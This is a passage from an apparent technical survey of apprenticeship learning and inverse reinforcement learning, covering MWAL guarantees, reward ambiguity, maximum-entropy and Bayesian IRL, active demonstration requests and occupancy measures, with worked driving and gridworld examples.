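### What the algorithm guarantees

Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε

if the apprentice has enough rounds and enough demonstrations. The proof combines two facts. In every round the planner returns the best policy for the opponent's current weights, so the margin under those weights is at least v*. And Freund and Schapire show that a player who updates weights in this way does almost as well, averaged over the rounds, as it would have done with the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The opponent's average result is therefore close to the worst-case margin of the final mix. Since that average is at least v*, the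 worst-case margin can only be slightly below v*.

"Slightly" here means about 4√(2 ln k / T) / (1 − γ), so the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. With 64 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, about 13,600 rounds are enough if the expert's feature expectations are known exactly. (The paper's formula has a smaller constant because the proof leaves out the factor of 4 from undoing step 5.) The standard Frank–Wolfe analysis of the projection method gave 26,000 rounds for the same problem. With 6,400 features, the number rises to about 29,000 here and 2.6 million under the Frank–Wolfe analysis.

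A sufficient number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is ε/3 when there are no other errors. Other errors reduce ε′. They include the planner's error, errors in the apprentice's own feature expectations, the missing ends of the recordings and any part of the reward that the features leave out. The planner's error simply adds to the final error, whereas Ambainis and Lim's analysis of the projection method needed a planner far more accurate than the target ε.

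The result is still a mixed policy. In the 2010 thesis *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed calls such policies unnatural because the guarantee holds only on average over the initial draw. In the driving example, the passenger gets Fast on 46% of trips, and on those trips the car is much less safe than the expert. Converting the mix into an ordinary policy removes the draw but leaves the averages unchanged. Syed also offers a linear program that directly finds an ordinary policy with the same guarantee when the apprentice has an explicit description of the environment.

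### The gain comes from knowing which features are good

Non-negative weights are a substantial assumption. They mean that more of each feature is never worse, so an engineer has to reverse the sign of any feature that measures something bad, such as the number of crashes. If the engineer gets a sign wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the passenger cares only about going slowly, the mix of Fast and Careful is worse than the expert by 0.077, because it is faster by that amount.

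An engineer who doesn't know whether a feature should raise or lower the reward can include both the feature and its negation. Non-negative weights on the pair can then do either. But Syed proves that an optimal mix must match the expert exactly on that feature, because one of the allowed rewards again penalizes any difference from the expert.

If the apprentice doesn't know the sign of either feature's weight, v* falls to zero and the only optimal mix is the one that matches the expert exactly, which uses Clumsy in 2 of 11 runs. If only the sign for speed is unknown, v* is still zero, but other mixes are also optimal. One third Fast and two thirds Careful, for example, matches the expert's speed and is 0.167 safer. The guarantee doesn't ensure this improvement, since any mix that matches the expert's speed and is at least as safe also achieves v* = 0.

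The number of features also reflects how much the apprentice knows about the reward. With a single feature of known sign, maximizing that feature maximizes the reward, so the apprentice can plan as usual and does not need an expert. At the other extreme, Syed considers one feature for each state, along with its negative. These features can express any reward that depends on the state, and the apprentice has to visit every state as often as the expert does.

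Even when the signs are known, the choice among the policies that beat the expert depends on the units of measurement, which have nothing to do with driving. If the engineer records speed in units half as large, every speed margin doubles, and the best mix now has Fast with probability 0.42 instead of 0.46, so the apprentice drives more slowly. It still beats the expert on both features, since doubling a positive margin leaves it positive.

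### A fast expert and a bad one

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method on a simulated three-lane highway with random traffic. The three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, each scored so that higher is better. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The other drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
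|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

MWAL's driver is at least as good as its expert in every column of this table, so it is at least as good under every allowed weighting. We can conclude this without knowing the true reward. The test is small, though, with three features whose signs the researchers knew, and neither expert was trying to drive well.

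The theorem explains why MWAL improved on the bad expert, where v* is positive. It doesn't explain why MWAL also improved on the fast expert, with fewer than half as many collisions. The fast expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can beat it when the opponent puts all the weight on speed, and v* is therefore zero.

Syed later gave a partial explanation. Many mixes can share the best worst-case margin. A *lexicographic* optimum is one of these that also has the largest possible second-worst margin, then the largest third-worst, and so on. Syed proves that the multiplicative-weights method converges to such an optimum if the margins at that optimum are all different. The proof doesn't cover the fast expert, where the margins for speed and staying on the road are both zero, but the lower collision rate is what a lexicographic optimum would produce.

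In the last row of the table, there was no expert. Setting μ_E to zero makes the apprentice maximize its worst-case value instead of its worst-case margin. The apprentice drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. The researchers' choice of feature scales, which in effect put safety first, had much to do with this. The speed feature ranged from 1/2 to 1, while the collision and off-road features were each 1/2 when all was well and 0 otherwise. Speed was therefore never lower than the other two, so the worst case always depended on collisions or leaving the road.

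The driver trained on the bad expert has the same figures as the driver trained on no expert, so those demonstrations made no visible difference. Better demonstrations can make a large difference. Suppose the expert in the running example scored 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on safety. Without demonstrations, the apprentice would still choose the mix that scores 0.577 on both, so it would score 0.22 lower than the expert for a passenger who cares only about speed. With demonstrations, it would follow Fast with probability 0.85 and beat the expert slightly on both features.

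### Maximizing the worst case itself

An apprentice can also use the expert to rule out rewards, and then maximize its worst-case value over the rewards that remain. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*. They assume that the expert is within ε of optimal under the true reward. (This ε measures the expert's imperfection, not the apprentice's error.) A reward is *consistent* with the demonstrations if the expert would be within ε of optimal under it. The apprentice then solves:

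choose ψ to maximize the minimum, over all consistent w, of w · μ(ψ)

Their example has two routes and two possible rewards.

| Route | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's choice) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent, because the expert's route is optimal under the first and only 20 short of optimal under the second. In Syed and Schapire's game, the apprentice takes the top route, because taking the bottom route at all would make it do worse than the expert under the first reward. In Huang and colleagues' version, the apprentice takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

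Neither answer is better in general. The bottom route breaks the apprenticeship guarantee, because the apprentice earns 10 less than the expert if the first reward is the true one. But the apprentice's lowest value over the consistent rewards is never below the expert's, provided the expert's policy is available to it. This is useful when a very bad outcome matters more than falling short of the expert, but it relies on the expert being nearly optimal, which Syed and Schapire don't assume.

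The set of consistent rewards can have exponentially many corners, and using multiplicative weights directly would require one weight for each. Huang and colleagues therefore give two other algorithms. The first is exact and runs in polynomial time, but is slow in practice. In the second, each player responds to the sum of the opponent's past choices plus random noise, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

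This approach also lets the apprentice work somewhere the expert has never been, as long as the features are the same. In one experiment, the expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the apprentice had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also contained a fifth. The apprentice favored the same terrain as the expert and avoided the fifth type completely. It did so because the demonstrations placed no limit on how bad the new terrain might be, even though they gave no evidence that it was harmful. The apprentice would have avoided a harmless or useful terrain in the same way.

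In a second experiment, the apprentice balanced a pole on a cart between two unfamiliar blocks. After seeing an expert avoid the left block, it stayed near the center, away from both blocks. A second expert, working with only the right block present, had moved freely towards it. When the apprentice had both experts' policies, it used more of the right-hand side.

### Beating every demonstration

The comparisons so far are with the expert's average. Suppose half of the expert's trips score 0.7 on both speed and safety, and the other half score 0.3. The apprentice that averages 0.577 on both beats the expert's average of 0.5 but scores below the better half of the trips. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) set a higher standard, under which the apprentice should beat each demonstration on every feature.

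They use cost features, for which lower is better, and write f_k(ξ) for the total of feature k along a trajectory ξ. Trajectory ξ *Pareto dominates* a demonstration if f_k(ξ) is no higher than the demonstration's total for every k. Its total cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weights, since no term of the weighted sum is larger. This holds even if the expert weighted the features differently in each demonstration. For example, an expert may drive fast when late for work and slowly with children in the car. An apprentice that only beats the expert's average could be too slow on the first kind of trip and too dangerous on the second.

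Often no trajectory dominates every demonstration, so Ziebart and colleagues measure how far the apprentice is from doing so. The *subdominance* of ξ with respect to a demonstration d on feature k is

max(0, α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(d)) + 1)

and the total is either the sum or the maximum over the features. It reaches zero only when the apprentice is better by at least 1/α_k on every feature. If α is 5 for both features, the required lead is 0.2. An apprentice that is ahead by 0.1 on one feature and behind by 0.2 on the other has subdominances of 0.5 and 2.

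The training procedure looks for cost weights whose optimal trajectory has the lowest average subdominance, adjusting the α values along the way. A poor demonstration is easy to beat by the full margin, so it has no influence on the result. Only demonstrations that the apprentice has not beaten by more than the margin influence it, and Ziebart and colleagues call these *support vectors*. In the version that uses the maximum, the apprentice is guaranteed to dominate a new demonstration from the same source with an average probability of at least 1 minus the share of support vectors in the training set. With 40 support vectors among 200 demonstrations, that probability is at least 80%.

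The researchers tested the method on recordings of 20 people moving a cursor to a target, with 200 pointing tasks for training and 100 for testing. The method's trajectories dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. The other 22% were better than the method's trajectory on at least one feature, so for those the apprentice could be worse under some weights. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a cost function that makes all the demonstrations as probable as possible, dominated 50%. That rate rose to at most 72% when the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data.

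Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) extend the method in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people often *satisfice*, or settle for a result that is good enough. They assume that a demonstrator has one or more cost functions, each with a threshold that an acceptable trajectory must stay below. The apprentice isn't given the costs or the thresholds, but the demonstration was acceptable, so any trajectory that costs no more is acceptable too. Zero subdominance therefore guarantees acceptability, provided the cost functions put non-negative weights on the features. They also drop the step of learning cost weights and train the policy directly to reduce subdominance.

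They tested several versions on five simulated control tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from an imperfect policy. The table compares their main version with behavior cloning and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behavior from the expert's. The first figure in each cell is how often the learner provably satisfied the demonstrator, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. The second is the average return on the true reward.

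| Task | Demonstrations' return | Behavior cloning | GAIL | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 0.19 / 70 | 2.24 / 200 | 2.64 / 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 0.00 / 164 | 0.00 / 256 | 1.03 / 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 0.00 / 671 | 6.40 / 601 | 1.63 / 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 0.00 / 1,283 | 3.99 / 1,595 | 1.93 / 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 8.73 / 526 | 0.00 / 489 | 1.44 / 1,688 |

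The subdominance method was the only one of the three to beat a random demonstration on acceptability in every task, and its return was above the demonstrations' average each time. But GAIL had a much higher acceptability rate on hopper and half-cheetah, and a method that learns from ranked demonstrations reached a higher return on hopper (2,657). Because the acceptability rates are ratios, they don't measure how often a demonstrator would have been satisfied in absolute terms.

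A method can have a high acceptability rate and a low return. GAIL had the highest acceptability rate on hopper, but its return was below the demonstrations' average. On lunar lander, a version of the subdominance method that learned its own features had the highest rate, 2.24, but an average return of −269. Dominating a demonstration on the listed features guarantees a better result only if the true reward depends solely on those features.

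When trained on human players' demonstrations of lunar lander, the main version of the subdominance method averaged 193, compared with 173 for the players. The other four versions scored between −487 and 6. Behavior cloning scored −75, the highest of the methods that don't use subdominance.

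## Does the apprentice need to find the expert's true reward?

The apprentice doesn't need to find the true reward if it works in the same environment as the expert and only has to match the expert's value. In the driving example, the projection method gave safety a negative weight, but its mix of policies still moved closer to the expert. The true reward matters when people want to use it in a new environment, learn from it what the expert wants, or improve on the expert by maximizing it. Behavior alone doesn't determine the reward, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to add assumptions about how the expert chooses actions.

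### Why many rewards explain the same behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and found that there are usually very many. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, and doubling any of them gives another. Even in the driving example, with its two features and non-negative weights, a wide range of weights remains possible. If an optimal driver always follows Careful, an observer learns only that the weight on speed is at most 7/13, because Careful is the best of the three policies for every such weight.

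A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Suppose a courier can take a small job, which pays at once, or a big job, which takes two steps:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Small job | 1 | 1 |
| Big job, first step | 0 | −90 |
| Big job, second step | 2 | 102 |

Reward B is reward A after shaping, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of −100 for the state halfway through the big job. The big job is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under A and −90 + 0.9 × 102 = 1.8 under B, so the courier takes it under both. In general, shaping adds each intermediate state's discounted potential to the total on arrival and subtracts the same amount on departure. The only potential left in the total is that of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

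In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any transformation other than shaping and multiplying by a positive number may change the optimal policy, unless more is known about the MDP.

A reward that depends on where an action leads is ambiguous in one more way, because only its average over the possible next states affects a policy's value. Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by shaping, positive scaling and moving reward between the possible next states without changing this average. An apprentice could do just as well by maximizing any reward that ranks policies in the same order as the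 true one.

All policies are equally good under the zero reward, so an apprentice that maximized it could do anything. Ng and Russell therefore look for a reward that separates the expert's policy from other policies as much as possible. Feature matching avoids the problem because its guarantee depends on the features and not on the guessed reward.

### Reusing the reward somewhere else

If the courier's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the big job is worth 1.78 under reward A and is still the better choice. Under reward B it is worth −90 + 0.89 × 102 = 0.78, so the small job is better. An apprentice that had settled on B would have behaved perfectly before the change but would then choose the wrong job. B would also mislead a person who read it into thinking that the courier hates starting big jobs and loves finishing them.

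A change in how the environment responds to actions can do the same. Suppose a shortcut ends in a traffic jam 10% of the time, and a driver gets a reward of 1 for a clear road and 0 for a jam. The shortcut is worth 0.9 on average. A reward of 0 for a clear road and 9 for a jam gives the same average, so both rewards explain why the driver prefers the shortcut to a main road worth 0.85. If jams on the shortcut become twice as common, it is worth 0.8 under the first reward and 1.8 under the second. The driver would then switch to the main road, but an apprentice with the second reward would keep taking the shortcut.

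In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such failures are always possible when the reward can be any function. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Take all the rewards that fit the expert's behavior in one environment. If the discount factor or the dynamics then change at all, the largest distance within this set is 1, the maximum. This holds for all three of the usual models of how an expert acts, and for arbitrarily small changes. (The result about discounting excludes environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.)

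These theorems are about the worst case. If the engineer knows, for example, that the reward is a weighted sum of speed and safety, many of the misleading alternatives can be ruled out. Demonstrations from several different environments can also reduce the ambiguity.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

One widely used way to choose among rewards comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Brian Ziebart and three colleagues published in 2008. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average features. They choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so that the model commits to as little as possible beyond the features it has to match. When actions have certain outcomes, the chosen distribution has the form

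P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here f(ξ) lists the feature totals of trajectory ξ, w is the vector of reward weights, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(ξ)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory whose reward is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For environments with random outcomes, a later version instead maximizes the expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the policy's choices in each state.

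The learner finds w by gradient ascent on the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's, so the weight on speed rises while the model drives too slowly and falls while it drives too fast. Training stops when the two averages match. A policy that follows the fitted model therefore has the guarantee of the feature-matching methods. (Some later adversarial methods also match the expert but never output a usable reward.)

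Suppose for simplicity that every trip follows one of three trajectories, whose features are those of Fast, Careful and Clumsy. The only mix that matches the expert is 4/11 Fast, 5/11 Careful and 2/11 Clumsy, and the formula produces it when the weights are 0.84 for speed and 1.04 for safety. Under this model, the expert cares about both features and makes frequent mistakes.

The apprentice could remove the mistakes by maximizing the inferred reward, but it would then rely on the model of the expert and give up the guarantee for every weighting. It would always choose Careful, which scores 1.19 under the inferred weights, compared with 0.96 for Fast and 0.27 for Clumsy. If the model is right about the passenger, this improves on the expert. But Careful scores only 0.3 on speed, so a passenger who cares mainly about speed would be worse off than with the expert.

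### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It starts from a *prior*, the probabilities before any demonstration, and updates them to a *posterior* as demonstrations arrive. The update needs a formula for how likely each action is under each reward. The usual choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* expert:

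P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b. The number β sets how reliable the expert is. The expert acts at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behavior as β grows.

For example, two candidate rewards might start with equal probability. Turning left is better than turning right by 1 under the first reward and worse by 1 under the second. With β = 2, the expert takes the better turn 88% of the time. One left turn raises the probability of the first reward to 0.88, and a second independent left turn raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.5, the first left turn would raise it only to 0.62.

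Demonstrations cannot distinguish between rewards that predict the same behavior, such as the courier's rewards A and B, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

### Feasible reward sets and imperfect demonstrators

A third approach keeps every reward under which the expert is optimal, without assigning probabilities to them. These rewards form the *feasible reward set*, which is described by linear inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. The method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator k's value falls short of the best possible by at most a given limit ε_k.

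In the driving example, suppose one demonstrator follows Fast, another follows Careful, and each is within 0.2 of optimal. The weight on speed must then be at least 5/13, because Fast is near optimal, and at most 9/13, because Careful is too. Together these bounds rule out more than half of the possible weights, even though neither driver needs to be the best for the passenger.

Kim and colleagues prove three main things, all on the assumption that the stated limits are correct for every reward they want to keep:

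- Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It makes the set strictly smaller if the new demonstrator spends enough time in unvisited state-action pairs and has a small enough ε. With 100 visited pairs and 20% of the time spent elsewhere, an ε below 0.002 suffices. (Rewards here are non-negative and add up to 1 over all pairs, so such small numbers are less strict than they look.)
- If some mix of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal policy, that optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Its shortfall is at most the mix's average ε plus the summed difference between how often the two visit each pair.
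- The same conclusion can hold with no near-optimal demonstrator. Every seriously wrong reward must then violate the limit of some demonstrator, which requires limits that are nearly exact.

They also construct cases where maximum-entropy IRL and a ranking method keep a fixed error, even though the bound in the second result is arbitrarily small.

These results don't yet guarantee a good apprentice. A constant reward satisfies every limit, however many demonstrators there are, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore pick, from the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one under which the demonstrators beat a known poor policy by the largest margin.

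They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten or lengthen a trip. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table gives the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward over 20 maps, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
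|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved in the second test because it gives a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. In another test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools, using demonstrators who could each operate only one tool. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

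An engineer may not know how far each demonstrator is from optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest treating the limits as settings, starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

People are not Boltzmann-rational. For example, they discount the future and react to risk in ways that the standard models leave out. Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the expert is slightly wrong. They assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, so errors in the inferred reward come only from the model.

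A wrong value of β does no harm in this setting, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. But any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 distance scale. For example, suppose reward B is the courier's true reward and the true discount factor is 0.89, so the courier takes the small job. A learner that assumes 0.9 would reject B, because the big job would then be the better choice under B. The same limit applies to errors in the model of the environment.

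Small errors in the expert's observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational expert acts almost at random under both a tiny reward and its negative, so the two policies are nearly identical, although the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

The results are more favorable for an apprentice that only needs to act well in the same environment. Skalse and Abate show in the longer paper that the Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the expert's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones and the expert takes every action at least occasionally. The expert's choices don't otherwise have to follow the Boltzmann formula. The condition fails if the expert has a consistent bad habit, such as always braking too late.

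With few demonstrations, β matters again because it determines how much the learner infers from each action. This is why Brown and Niekum's bound on the loss often failed to hold when they overestimated the demonstrator's reliability.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains that recordings of behavior are far more plentiful than human ratings, so IRL would be very useful if a roughly right model of people gave a roughly right reward. If it doesn't, the essay concludes, researchers should probably give up on IRL as a way to learn preferences. The theorems describe worst cases, and there is some evidence that typical cases are milder. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the expert caused large errors in the reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

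Pure feature matching needs no model of the expert's rationality. Its guarantee is the same whether the expert drives fast out of habit, impatience or a misjudgment of the road.

### Limits on the loss in bad cases

A posterior over rewards lets the apprentice estimate how badly it might be doing. Brown and Niekum's bound, which needed far fewer demonstrations than Syed and Schapire's, works in four steps:

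1. Sample many rewards from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the value that the apprentice's policy loses relative to the optimal policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses.
4. Report a high percentile, such as the 95th.

This percentile is the *value at risk*. With 1,000 independent samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates it, and about the 962nd gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

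A policy with a low average loss can still have a small chance of disaster. For example, across 100 equally likely rewards, one policy might lose 1 under 98 of them and 200 under the other two, while another always loses 5.

| | Average loss | 95% value at risk | 99% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 4.98 | 1 | 200 |
| Second policy | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first policy looks slightly better on average and much better by the 95% value at risk, because that measure ignores everything beyond the 95th percentile. The danger shows up only in the 99% figure, so an engineer has to choose the percentile with the rarest important case in mind.

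Each loss in this calculation is an average over many runs, as is the value in the apprenticeship guarantee. Suppose one feature is 1 on trips with a crash and 0 otherwise, and the reward weights are at most 1 in size. An apprentice that crashes on one extra trip in 100 then loses at most 0.01, which a guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows. A hundred demonstrations might not include a single crash, so they would provide little evidence about whether the expert crashes once in 1,000 trips or once in 100,000. To control rare disasters, an engineer needs a separate limit on how often they happen, or a feature scale on which one crash causes a large loss.

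### Learning the reward or learning what to do

An apprentice can also reduce its uncertainty by asking for particular demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ondrej Bajgar and colleagues, distinguishes two goals that lead to different requests. A scientist studying why mice move through a maze as they do wants to know the reward itself, while an apprentice only needs to know which actions are good. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives either 5 or 7. The apprentice already knows to choose the second action, though the scientist would still want to know its exact reward.

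One standard for the apprentice is to be *probably approximately correct* (PAC), which means that, given the demonstrations so far, its regret against the optimal policy is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The apprentice can meet this standard even though the expert makes mistakes, because it can learn which action is best and then always take it. But the probability is computed from the posterior, so it is only as trustworthy as the prior and the model of the expert.

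Their method for choosing requests, PAC-EIG, uses the apprentice's *immediate regret* in each state, which is the value lost by taking the apprentice's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If this is below ε(1 − γ) in every state, the total regret is below ε, because the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). The method classifies each alternative to the apprentice's action as no better, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state expected to give the most information about these categories.

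Bajgar and colleagues show why a simpler rule, which seeks information about the regret itself, fails. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0, and two others have rewards of 50 and −100, but the apprentice doesn't know which is which. It takes the safe action, so its regret is certain to be 50. Under the rule, a demonstration has no value because the regret is already known, although it would probably show the apprentice how to gain 50.

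An earlier method, ActiveVaR, requests a demonstration where the value at risk is highest, but this can also lead it to request a less useful demonstration. Suppose the apprentice chooses first between rewards of +2 and −2, then between +10 and −10, without knowing which action gives which reward. The value at risk is highest at the first choice, because the apprentice could still make both mistakes from there. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting at either choice, the expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right action at the first choice lowers it to 9.5, while learning it at the second lowers it to 1.

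### How many requests are enough

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches the PAC standard after a limited number of requests on average. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be a state where the apprentice's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best one by ε(1 − γ) or more, where |S| is the number of states. The expert would behave differently in that state depending on whether the apprentice's action is good or bad, so a demonstration there provides at least a certain amount of information. The total uncertainty is finite, and dividing it by this minimum gives the bound:

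4 log(3) |S|² |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here |A| is the number of actions. For a 10 by 10 gridworld with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about nine trillion requests. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the method cannot get stuck forever.

Other methods can get stuck. The first experiment used a 6 by 6 grid containing mud, water and lava with unknown penalties, and a jail cell that the agent could not leave. A method from 2023 requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It requested every demonstration from the jail cell, because all actions are equally good there and the expert acts at random. PAC-EIG and a version that seeks information about the reward both found an optimal policy within 10 requests in all 16 trials.

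The second experiment used 10 by 10 grids with a random reward in each cell and only two starting cells. Each request returned a single action. A version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states had zero regret against the optimal policy by request 50, and met the PAC standard with ε = δ = 0.1. The reward-seeking version and ActiveVaR did worse, since they also spent requests on cells that the apprentice would rarely visit. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as those two, so the weighting seems to have made the difference. (The paper's journal version credits the result to PAC-EIG without mentioning the weighting.)

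On 8 by 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, learning the reward and learning to act required much the same information. Both new methods and ActiveVaR performed about equally well, and better than the other methods.

The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the apprentice knew β, so the experiments show how to choose requests only for the case where the model of the expert is right.

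### Why a good performer may be a poor teacher

In all of these methods, the expert simply performs the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this is the best way to teach. They describe a game in which a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may therefore choose an action partly for what the robot can learn from it, as well as for its immediate reward.

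In their example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5. The average of such values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, for a total of 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 at the start but gains about 4 overall. Making one of each is best whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

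Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment with a simulated person and robot on a grid. The person steered first, and the robot then took over from a random cell. The reward was a weighted sum of features, each centered on a known location. An ordinary expert went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An expert who was teaching also visited other good areas. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations inferred the reward more accurately than those that learned from ordinary ones. They also had lower regret, which is the reward lost relative to a robot that knew the true reward. They did best when they assumed the person was moderately reliable. A robot that assumed perfect behavior could not distinguish between the many rewards that would produce the same path, and one that assumed random behavior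 learned nothing.

Teaching of this kind helps only an apprentice that infers a reward and then plans with it. A feature-matching apprentice would copy the detours. Its guarantee would be relative to the teaching demonstration, which earns less reward than the expert could have earned by just doing the task.

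## How are the guarantees carried to large problems and unknown environments?

The algorithms described so far suit small problems. They solve a full planning problem in every round, and they need the exact probability of each next state and a list of hand-written features. These requirements can be met in a gridworld, but not for a car with hundreds of sensor readings. Later methods drop one or more of the requirements, but usually lose part of the guarantee.

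### Occupancy measures

Most of these methods work with a policy's *occupancy measure*, the average discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Suppose a car starts in the left lane, moves to the right lane with probability one half at each step, and stays there once it has moved. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 10. The car spends 1.82 of them in the left lane and 8.18 in the right. Of the 1.82 left-lane steps, it chooses to stay on 0.91 and to move on 0.91.

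A policy's value is the sum of r(s, a) ρ_π(s, a) over all states and actions. This holds for every reward function, including those that no weighted sum of features can express.

Only some sets of numbers are possible occupancy measures. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = P(s_0 = s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

For the left lane, this gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1.82. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves that any non-negative numbers satisfying these *Bellman flow constraints* are the occupancy measure of an ordinary policy. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its number. An apprentice can therefore search over occupancy measures and then convert the result into a policy.

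### How the reward class sets the distance

In terms of occupancy measures, the apprentice's worst-case shortfall is

max over r in the reward class of Σ_{s, a} r(s, a) [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)]

This formula depends on the policies only through the difference between their occupancy measures, and the reward class determines how much each difference counts. The table shows this for the three driving policies and the expert at (0.5, 0.5).

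| Allowed weights | Worst-case shortfall | Fast | Careful | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Largest shortfall on one feature | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between feature expectations | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
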